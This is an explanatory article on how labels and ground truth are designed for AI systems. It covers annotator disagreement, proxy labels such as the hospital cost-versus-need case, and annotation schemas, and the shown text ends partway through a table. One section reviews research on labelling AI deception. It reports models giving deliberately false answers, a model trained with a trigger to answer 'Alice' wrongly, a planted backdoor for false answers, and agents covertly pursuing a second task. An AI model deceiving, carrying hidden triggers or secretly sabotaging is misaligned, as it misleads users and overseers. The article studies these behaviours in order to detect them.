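# Designing labels and ground truth for AI systems when the right answer is ambiguous or set by a schema

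## What is a label, and why can a task lack a single right answer?

In machine learning, a label is a recorded judgement about an item, such as "toxic" for an online comment, "bird" for a photograph, or "better" for one of two chatbot replies. The people who make these judgements are called annotators. Many are crowd-workers, and some are experts, such as doctors. Developers train an AI system on some labelled items and test it on others, and in both cases the label stands in for the right answer.

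Usually several annotators judge each item, and the project keeps one answer, often the majority's, as the gold label. The ground truth is the full set of answers that developers use to train or score a model. The term suggests that a fact existed before anyone labeled the item. That is a fair description for "What is the capital of Italy?", but it is much less clear what the fact would be for "Is this comment toxic?" Toxicity here is the construct, meaning the property that the project wants its labels to capture, and competent people can understand it differently.

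An annotation schema lists and defines the permitted labels, gives rules for deciding between them, and specifies the format of the answer. Longer outputs, such as essays or medical advice, rarely fit a short list of labels, so projects often grade them with a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades outputs or checks them against a rubric.

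### Four uses of a label

Many labels serve as training targets. The model outputs a probability for each permitted label, a loss function measures how far that output is from the recorded label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The common cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. For example, a model might assign a probability of 80% to "toxic" for a comment. If the annotator labeled the comment "toxic", the loss is 0.22 and training raises that probability slightly. If the annotator labeled it "not toxic", the loss is 1.61 and training lowers the probability more sharply. When annotators would disagree about a comment, what the model learns from it therefore depends on which annotator labeled it.

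Labels can also supply a reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Annotators cannot rate millions of outputs, so developers commonly train a second model on the annotators' ratings or comparisons and use its scores as the reward. Labels also serve as the answer key for a benchmark, where a model's accuracy is the share of items on which its output matches the gold label. Human labels are the standard for checking a judge model, too. Developers compare a sample of its grades with grades from people before relying on it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that safety labels are now used in training, reward and evaluation, and that both people and language models write them.

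These uses can overlap. Since 2017 Google's Jigsaw unit has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity and closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. In 83 of them researchers tested it against other labels, in 61 they used it to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to remove toxic text from training data. Some researchers also trained models on its scores and then evaluated those models with it, so a model that inherited the service's errors scored well. Comparing the service with human labels offered only limited protection, because the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually came from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's own training data. In those cases, a close match showed only that the service had learned the scheme.

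### Why annotators differ

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the tweet "U r going to jail." as an example of a message that divides annotators. Suppose five people rate it for toxicity, using the definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*: a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The raters and their reasons are invented.

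Ana pictures a stranger menacing someone and answers "toxic", while Ben answers "not toxic" because he pictures two friends joking over a board game. The tweet doesn't show who "u" is, and the two might well agree if they could see the rest of the thread. Carla also pictures a menacing stranger, but she doubts that such a short jibe is "likely" to make anyone leave. The definition gives no threshold for "likely", so she answers "not toxic". Dev, who has received threats online, answers "toxic" because he considers any menace harmful, wherever a project draws its line. Eva thinks the tweet is harmless but clicks "toxic" by mistake. The gold label becomes "toxic" by three votes to two, though it would have been "not toxic" by the same margin without Eva's mistake.

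*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what divides Ana from Ben from what divides Ana from Carla. A task is ambiguous if it provides too little information to identify a unique interpretation. It is vague if it does not make clear where to draw the line. The paper's example of ambiguity is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!", which raters must classify as derogatory or not. An American rater may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may read it as a slur from the Second World War. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) applies the distinction to single words. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, while "tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height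 at which it begins to apply. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Once a project has decided that "harmful" means emotional harm, it still has to decide how much distress counts.

Either condition can leave an item with more than one correct response, which Guerdan and colleagues call task indeterminacy. They propose collecting every response to an item that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, and counting a model as right if it gives any of them. For the jail tweet, both "toxic" and "not toxic" would count. In a simulation with artificial data, scoring against a single gold label understated the model's performance, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items. This follows almost directly from the definition, because accepting more answers gives the model more ways to be right. Deciding which interpretations are reasonable is harder, and again requires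 human judgement.

Dev's case is about values and experience. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ participants, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. But Xu and Jurgens (2026), who surveyed over 120 works on annotator disagreement in *Beyond Consensus*, report that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences in less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are.

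Mistakes are hard to spot, even though they are easy to define. Xu and Jurgens cite an experiment across four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time. Some of that is surely carelessness, but a careful annotator who finds an item borderline may also answer differently on two days.

Sandri and colleagues examined 2,574 tweets on which five crowd-workers had disagreed about offensiveness. They attributed about 66% of the disagreements mainly to subjectivity, 20% to ambiguity (chiefly sarcasm, metaphor and other figurative language), 14% to missing information and under 1% to sloppy work. Around 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement. The subjectivity figure deserves some caution because the linguists who sorted the tweets did not question the annotators, and they inferred personal bias partly from a tweet being about a divisive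 topic. The figure for sloppy work is probably so low because the project's strict quality control had already excluded poor workers.

The causes matter because they call for different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and checks where annotators have misunderstood the task, clearer wording where the policy is open to interpretation, and, where values differ, deliberation about whose views to include. They concede that the last two causes overlap. For example, one published set of principles for AI systems asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and anyone who makes that wording more precise has to choose whose idea of equality to adopt.

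Labelers can disagree even when they are experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate.

### Answers that are right by stipulation

Some outputs are right only because someone decided they are. In the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, E11.9 is the code for type 2 diabetes without complications. It is correct because the editors of the classification chose it, not because of anything about the disease, and a hospital system that returns a different code for the same diagnosis is wrong. The same is true of a program that must return a record with fixed fields, or one that marks the names in a text as persons, places or organisations. Disagreement remains even in these tasks.

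CoNLL03 is a collection of Reuters news stories in which annotators marked each name as a person, a location, an organisation or "miscellaneous". Several teams have since corrected it. In *Different Tastes of Entities*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 names whose labels differed between the original and the most recent version. They attributed 160 of the differences to changed guidelines, 21 to annotators' errors and 19 to ambiguous text. In the recent version, "Atlanta" in "the flight to Atlanta" is an organisation, because the revisers wanted labels to depend less on context and decided to treat public facilities that way. The guidelines also determine what counts as an error. When two annotators of Bavarian text disagreed over whether the supermarket chain Edeka, mentioned as a destination, was a location or an organisation, Peng and colleagues had to record an error under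 the Bavarian guideline, although some versions of the English one would allow either answer.

Rules can also fail to determine a label when the text leaves out a necessary fact. Peng and colleagues gave 27 students a seven-minute introduction and a walk through the original guideline. The students applied some odd conventions well, such as labelling the visiting team an organisation and the home team a location in the sports line "LA CLIPPERS AT NEW YORK". They disagreed on "William Hill" because the sentence did not show whether the name meant the businessman or the betting firm he founded. The schema limited their answers to its permitted types but could not provide the fact they needed to choose the right one.

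A schema that requires a whole record leaves even more room for different correct answers. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators read each Reddit comment, picked what they took to be its main toxic implication, and filled in fields such as whom it concerns and whether it attributes a behaviour, a quality or a situation to them. One comment discussed the Turkish earthquake and President Erdogan's turn away from secularism. One annotator recorded that Muslim Turks suffer harm, another that Erdogan behaves badly, and the third that his government does. All three records were in the required form, and the annotators agreed that all three were correct.

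Schouten and colleagues reviewed 47 English comments in this way. The annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of them, depending on the field. After they corrected slips and accepted equally correct answers, agreement was at least 72% for every field. These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the schema works, because the annotators could see one another's answers when they classified their own disagreements, and they did so only for comments where they had already agreed on the opening questions.

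A team can write rules so tight that only one answer is possible. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline under which a comment is derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Everyone who applies it correctly gets the same result, but if the list is badly chosen, the labels are a poor guide to whether comments are derogatory.

### Noise or information

For decades, researchers treated differences between annotators as noise. Early work on language processing dealt with narrow tasks, such as parsing sentences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recounts that researchers assumed such tasks had one correct solution, which experts could supply, so they considered a deviating label a mistake. They also had reason to remove wrong labels, which harm the models that learn from them and the benchmarks that contain them.

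There is also a statistical argument, which *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) traces to survey research. A person who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in the next, but the average of the reports comes close to the true figure. The same model for annotation is *observed label = true label of the item + error*. Collecting more labels brings the project closer to the true label if the errors are random. If an item misleads all annotators in the same direction, adding annotators repeats the mistake and makes the wrong label look more certain.

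The model also assumes that each item has one true label, which Plank (2022) disputes in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank accepts the majority vote for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. But a question like "Is this comment toxic?" may have several plausible answers, and Plank calls such differences human label variation. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. Plank does not count errors, such as lapses of attention, as variation. Plank argues that the spread of answers carries information about the item and about the people who will live with the system, and that developers who keep only a single gold label lose this information when they build the data, train the model and score it. As evidence, Plank cites work on natural language inference, the task of judging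 whether one sentence follows from another, that found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), the source of Sandri and colleagues' tweets, adds that tweets with low agreement still helped to train a detector of offensive language, which would be unexpected if their labels were random.

Xu, Santosh and Plank go further and argue that developers should preserve variation in labels because it represents people's differing values, whether or not it improves a model. They recognise that many systems must still deliver one decision, and compare this to a court that issues a single binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions with it.

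Plank's position is weakest on how to separate variation from error, which Plank names as an open problem. In the jail example, Eva's misclick looks exactly like Ana's label. Later uses of the term have not always kept variation and error distinct. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) says human label variation arises when several annotators give the same item different labels, which would include Eva's misclick.

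Neither view fits every task. *Agreeing to Disagree* separates tasks roughly by subject. When annotators disagree about parts of speech, it considers unclear guidelines the more likely cause, and adjudication (a discussion or an expert's decision) can usually settle the matter. For offensive language, it recommends that projects not force agreement. Chew and colleagues prefer to test each task, and they offer a method for estimating whether its labels behave as if they had one shared truth or a different one for each annotator. Any such test needs the individual ratings, which is why Plank urges projects to publish them, even if only for a small part of the data. Many projects keep only the majority's answer, so someone who sees the label "toxic" can't tell that two of the five raters chose a different label, or why.

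## What should the label measure?

The five people who rated the jail tweet disagreed over a question someone else had chosen. Before annotation begins, a project's designers have to decide which construct they care about and what to record in its place. Often they can't record the construct directly, so they use a proxy, which is something easier to observe that stands in for it. Projects use medical bills as a proxy for a patient's need for care, arrests for the number of crimes a defendant has actually committed, a user's approval for the quality of an answer, and passing tests for usable code. A model can learn to predict a proxy accurately even when the proxy is a poor guide to the construct.

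Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urge computer scientists to borrow two ideas from the social sciences, reliability and construct validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives roughly the same result, provided the construct hasn't changed. Construct validity, which they stress is always a matter of degree, is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture and how useful it is for the purpose at hand. Their example of unreliability is a formula that many US school districts used to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have improved that much. Even a perfectly steady score would lack validity if test results reflect only part of what makes a teacher good.

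Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels between an idea and a label to show where in a project these problems arise. Suppose a team wants to know how much demeaning text a chatbot produces. It starts with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by "demeaning" and every group it might apply to. The team narrows this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition in terms of things people can observe. It might choose three social groups and count sentences that compare them to animals, objects or diseases. The third level is the instruments, such as annotation guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts, and the fourth is the measurements.

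Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, defined stereotypes only broadly, so crowd-workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. A more precise written definition would also have given outsiders something to dispute. People with disabilities might point out that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", but they are unlikely to notice the omission in a scoring script.

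### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from US health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so software ranks the candidates. Ideally it would pick those who would benefit most, but that requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and developers then predict next year's medical costs as a proxy for need. Need has therefore replaced benefit, and cost has replaced need, before any training starts. Both substitutions are defensible, since sicker patients do tend to cost more, insurers keep good records of costs, and the programmes exist partly to save money.

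Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, together with their bills and medical records. They took patients with the same risk score and compared them by race, once on cost and once on health. With *R* for the score and *Y* for the outcome, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy

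E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

which means that Black and White patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average. With cost as *Y*, the algorithm roughly passed. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. With health as *Y*, it failed. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score.

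Both results can hold because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on possible causes, including poverty-related barriers to care, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, but this didn't help because the bias entered through the label.

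The study's most quoted figure, that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation and not from a new label. The researchers replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model has in advance.

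To test the effect of the label, they trained three new models in the same way on the same patients' data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
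| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first set of predictions to the last, even though the three sets correlated strongly and a developer could defend any of the labels. The doctors who made the final choice from the hospital's scores corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

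The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company kept its data and training method but switched to a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement comes from the choice of measure, since the new label included health and the researchers measured the bias in chronic conditions. The number of recorded conditions is also only a proxy for health needs. A condition usually enters the record only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients with poor access to care probably have more needs than their records show.

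### What a deception label has to assume

Whether an AI system is being deceptive depends on what it believes and what it is trying to achieve. To build a deception detector, developers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are missing. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome.

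False statements are an imperfect proxy for deception, because a false statement may be an honest mistake, and even a deliberate one may not be deceptive. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help to make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to frustrate the user. It seems to have been trying to refuse while still obeying the format, since it probably would not have disclosed the wrong answer if it had meant to mislead the user.

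To call a statement deceptive, then, a labeler must assume that the model believed otherwise at that moment and made the statement to mislead. Smith and colleagues take a practical view of belief, on which a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps people predict its behavior. This works well for animals because their goals are fairly obvious, so an observer can guess what a dog believes from what it does. But a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. In a plain conversation, its only actions are further statements, and when two of them conflict, it is unclear which one reflects what the model believes.

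The assumption about intent fails if the behaviour is a reflex. Researchers trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user was called Alice. The model probably wasn't trying to influence Alice's beliefs, just as an opossum playing dead isn't trying to influence a predator's. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would play differently against an opponent who seemed certain to call. Telling these cases apart requires experiments that vary what the listener appears to believe, so a single transcript isn't enough.

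Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, pressures models to contradict facts they know or have just read. In one prompt, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents after a security incident, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, with lines such as "I snap to attention". MASK would count this as dishonest, though a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying. Smith and colleagues asked four models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and three found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers admit that asking the question may have made the models suspicious. Their objection to counting role-play as dishonesty also assumes that a model has a character of its own behind the role,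 which is less obvious for a language model than for an actor.

Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt stated that Gemini was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. When the prompt told Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen, it stopped as soon as the user said it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the plain statement actually changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen was false but sincere, and a labeler who compared that claim with the model's usual answer would wrongly record a lie.

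### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find none sufficient. A project can ignore intent and apply the label only to statements that the model believes to be false. It still has to establish what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs remain a problem. Relying on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers is safer, because a written plan to deceive is hard to misread. But this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan, and a detector trained on such labels may only learn to recognise talk of deceiving.

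Other researchers train a model on invented documents to give it a particular belief. This doesn't always work, and checking whether it has requires the same tests as for any other belief. Studying agents at work gives better evidence, since an agent's actions can contradict its words, but realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations for its behavior. Developers can also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it catches strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but argue that nobody could show this without examples of strategic lies, which are missing.

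Researchers who have built datasets since then have mostly chosen to label knowing falsehoods. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally, asking again under pressure, and treating a contradiction as a candidate lie. Models' answers vary somewhat at random, so a contradiction may not be a lie. The researchers then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, and about 25% of the labels changed. For one type, in which a model judges a text differently when told that it wrote the text itself, 46% changed.

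Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of the lie types. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random truth, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers suggest that some of their labeled lies may have been reflexes or changed beliefs, which would have taught the detectors to spot a type of situation instead of a lie.

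Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, respond to Smith and colleagues with a narrower label. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly shows it, for example in a tool's output; the model states it in its output once the pressure to deny it is gone; or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Their dataset of 163,016 transcripts relies mainly on the first kind, so that anyone can check the label from the transcript alone. About three-quarters of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing material.

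Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. But they based that estimate on another language model's judgements under a similar definition, so it shows that the labels follow the definition, not how well the definition captures deception. The definition excludes misleading truths and doesn't require intent to mislead. Most of the transcripts also contain words that the model under study never produced, so it is hard to justify saying that the model lied in them.

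*The Point of No Return* (2026) covers some of what that definition leaves out. It describes five settings in which deception is advantageous but not prompted. In one, a financial adviser earns a higher commission on a worse product, and recommending that product counts as deceptive. This label covers misleading advice as well as false statements, and follows mechanically from facts the researchers control. But a model could also recommend the worse product because it compared the two badly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that even an experiment that finds a mechanism for deception inside a model may not show whether the goal came from the prompt or from training.

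### Checking a proxy

Jacobs and Wallach list several checks that a designer can run before trusting a proxy. The easiest is to repeat the measurement. If Hopkins and colleagues had asked the models each neutral question several times, they could have seen how often the answer changed without any pressure. But a proxy can be highly repeatable, as hospital bills are, and still be consistently wrong.

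A designer can also ask whether the proxy looks reasonable (face validity) and whether it covers all of the construct and nothing else (content validity). In one MASK example, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they do. The model said yes but made up reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK scored the reply as honest because it checked only whether the model admitted that the staff knew. Reading a few dozen transcripts would expose such gaps. Still, reviewers notice only what they think to look for, and an entire industry thought cost was a reasonable proxy. The research group EleutherAI reported a similar gap after a lie-detection contest, in which many of the lies were about facts that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

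To check convergent validity, the designer compares the proxy with another measure of the same construct. Smith and colleagues had a language model read whole MASK transcripts, and its verdicts often differed from the benchmark's labels. Such a mismatch doesn't settle which measure is wrong, although on manual inspection the researchers frequently agreed with the language model. Agreement can also mislead because, as Jacobs and Wallach note, two crime-risk scores that both treat arrests as crimes will match without being right. Asking a model what it believes has a similar weakness. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that a model in which researchers had planted a hidden trigger for false answers could report high belief in those answers.

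Discriminant validity concerns whether the proxy has picked up something other than the intended construct. In the hospital data, it had picked up access to care. A designer of deception labels would check whether they mostly track role-play or agreement with the user. The designer has to suspect the other construct first and then have a decent measure of it. Related constructs should correlate to some extent, and there is no rule for how much correlation is too much.

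A proxy has predictive validity if it predicts things that it should be related to but that nobody built into it. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests to check this. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on their simple falsehoods and tested them on agents secretly working on a second task. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.987, which is good evidence that the labels are useful for catching sabotage. It is weaker evidence about strategic deception, because the researchers had told the agents to pursue the second task, and an agent that follows instructions may have no deceptive aim of its own.

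The last check, consequential validity, concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the measurements. A designer can check some of these effects before release by training models on several defensible labels and comparing whom each one selects, as in the hospital experiments. The comparison can show who gains and who loses a place in a care programme, but people still have to decide which patients should come first. Other effects appear only in use. Jacobs and Wallach report that some schools began teaching to the test once districts started evaluating teachers by their students' scores, which changed what the scores meant.

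## How does an annotation schema define the correct answer?

After a team decides what its labels should measure, it writes an annotation schema that explains how to assign them. The schema therefore determines which answers count as correct. Some of its effects come from deliberate rules, such as one stating that quoting a slur to criticise it isn't hate speech. Others come from choices that seem to affect only the layout, such as whether two questions appear on the same screen.

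### The parts of a schema

A schema has to define the unit that receives one label. For the jail tweet, the unit was a single tweet without its thread, so Ana and Ben had to imagine who was talking to whom. Longer material can be divided in more ways. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents notice risks in everyday tasks such as managing files or smart-home devices. Because one label for an agent's whole record would hide where things went wrong, the researchers cut each record at a point where the risk matters, let the model under test continue, and label only its next step. They label its written reasoning separately from its action, because a model can recognise a danger and go ahead anyway.

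The options in a schema determine which differences the labels can show. Shang and colleagues use a panel of judge models, which they checked against human annotators. The panel gives each action one of six labels: carrying out the request, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, gathering more data, proposing an alternative, or refusing. Another label records whether the action was safe. If that were the only label, a model that refused every request could look perfect.

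More options also give annotators more ways to differ. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two annotators independently checked whether an intervention inside a language model had restored correct answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 on a two-way label and 0.54 on a five-level scale.

A schema's definitions have to fit the labeling options it gives annotators. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) collected new labels for tweets that an earlier team had sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Kern and colleagues found the earlier limit of one label per tweet too restrictive, so they let annotators choose both hate speech and offensive language. But their definition of offensive language still covered only language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech".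 An annotator who followed this definition literally could never apply both labels to the same words, although the tutorial showed a tweet that deserved both.

Decision rules and examples cover cases that the definitions leave open. Under the same tutorial's rules, a tweet discussing someone else's hate speech isn't itself hate speech. Annotators were to label the example, a tweet complaining about the name of the Washington Redskins football team, as offensive.

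OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for people who draft content policies for a moderation model, includes a sample policy on spam. The policy defines terms such as "unsolicited promotion", sorts messages by severity, and gives an example for each rule. Fraud has the highest severity. Each message gets two labels, one for whether it is spam and one for whether it asks for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is not itself spam, but it violates the policy because it asks for spam.

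The sample also shows how easily a borderline rule can fail. Its severity levels are 0, 2, 3 and 4. Labelers are supposed to lower the severity of an unclear case by one, but this would move a level 2 message to level 1, which the policy doesn't define. Labelers might then disagree about whether to round down to 0, which permits the message, or leave it at 2, which forbids it.

An "unclear" option would have let Ana and Ben record that the tweet didn't contain enough information. Hurried annotators may also use it to skip hard cases, and the project team still has to decide what to do with the "unclear" labels. OpenAI recommends passing ambiguous content to a person. Shang and colleagues excluded outputs from their main results when the judges reached no majority. That avoids forcing a verdict, but it probably removes some of the hardest cases from the score.

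The order of questions also matters. Kern and colleagues cite an experiment by Beck and others in which annotators labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. The order of the items can have a similar effect. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts by how subjective they were, and one noticed their own tendency to give lower scores after several very subjective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, which keeps such effects from repeatedly affecting the same texts but can make annotators disagree for reasons unrelated to their views.

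### How a disagreement becomes a rule

Teams rarely get a schema right at the first attempt, so they usually run a pilot in which several people label a small sample, then look at where the labels differ. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that when a schema is meant to settle the answer, a disagreement means either that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules were inadequate. The team corrects the label in the first case and rewrites the schema in the second.

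Suppose a team pilots its toxicity schema on the jail tweet, gets the same three-to-two split, and asks the five raters for their reasons. Eva misclicked, so the team only needs to correct her label. Ana and Ben lacked context, so the team could show them the thread, which changes the unit of annotation, or tell raters to assume that the people involved are strangers. Carla doubted that one jibe would drive anyone away, while Dev counted any menace as toxic. The team might settle that disagreement by adding a rule that a threat of punishment is toxic however short it is.

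If the team adopts the rules about strangers and threats, all five raters should answer "toxic". The rules make that label correct, so Ben has to give it even if he was right about the two friends.

The team then has to relabel what it labeled under the old rules. Otherwise the dataset contains two definitions of toxicity under the same name, and similar tweets can have opposite labels with nothing in the data to explain the difference to anyone training a model on it. Changing the guidelines can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues traced most of the differences they sampled between two versions of the CoNLL03 news stories to changed guidelines.

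A team may need to repeat this loop several times. Shang and colleagues refined their definitions over several rounds in which people examined the judges' errors and disagreements, and then audited the whole process again. They developed their six action options in a similar way, by grouping behaviours that recurred in models' outputs.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually record only the label, so the project loses track of which rule they applied to each item. It proposes recording the rule as well. If two annotators then cite different rules for the same item, the rules probably conflict and the schema should specify which takes priority. If they cite the same rule and still disagree, the problem is more likely the rule's wording.

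### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

A team that revises its rules until all annotators agree is assuming that they should agree. Röttger and colleagues argue that this assumption is a choice, and that dataset creators should make it openly. In descriptive annotation, dataset creators invite annotators to apply their own beliefs, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, dataset creators write one belief into the guidelines and ask annotators to apply it even if they disagree. Either approach can suit the same subject. A researcher studying how people see hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

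To show the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked the descriptive group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked the prescriptive group whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and gave that group detailed guidelines. The third group, a control, received the prescriptive question and a short definition but no further guidance.

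Pairs of annotators in the descriptive group agreed on 73.9% of posts on average, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (kappa 0.20). In the prescriptive group, they agreed on 93.7% (kappa 0.78). The control group agreed on 72.5% (kappa 0.15), and its disagreements did not fall on systematically different posts from the descriptive group's.

The control group matters most for existing datasets, because many of them rest on a question and a sentence or two of definition. The people running such a project may think they have imposed a standard when their annotators are mostly giving their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground" because the labels neither follow one rule consistently nor represent a known range of views. The definition of toxicity in the jail example is about as short as the control group's.

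The experiment covers only 200 tweets and two labels. The high agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines in the same way, but not that the guidelines describe hate speech well.

Developers can use descriptive labels to find items that people disagree about, to model the views of different groups, or to estimate how many users would accept a system's decision. It is hard to use these labels to train a system that must follow one policy. Taking the majority vote gives each item a single label, but the policy those labels imply isn't written down anywhere.

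Descriptive data also needs many annotators from the right population. Röttger and colleagues suggest dozens or even hundreds per item, and mention a study that asked 641 people about only 15 examples.

Prescriptive labels suit a system that must behave in one specified way. Disagreement between annotators is then a useful but noisy signal of annotation quality, and outsiders can read the guidelines and object to them. But the labels are weak evidence of what annotators or the public believe, and the people who write the guidelines may leave out minority views. Annotators also still have to use personal judgement, even with detailed rules. Facebook's moderation guidelines ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

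### Five versions of one form

Kern and colleagues tested whether the annotation form affects the labels and, through them, the trained model. They recruited 917 US annotators through the crowd-work platform Prolific to label 3,000 tweets. All the annotators read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the form, which differed only in how they arranged the two questions about hate speech and offensive language. Three people labeled each tweet in each version.

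The researchers trained separate copies of BERT, a language model often adapted to classify text, on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets. They tested every model on the other 750 tweets, with the labels from all five versions pooled, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't.

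| Version of the form | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Accuracy on offensive language | Accuracy on hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
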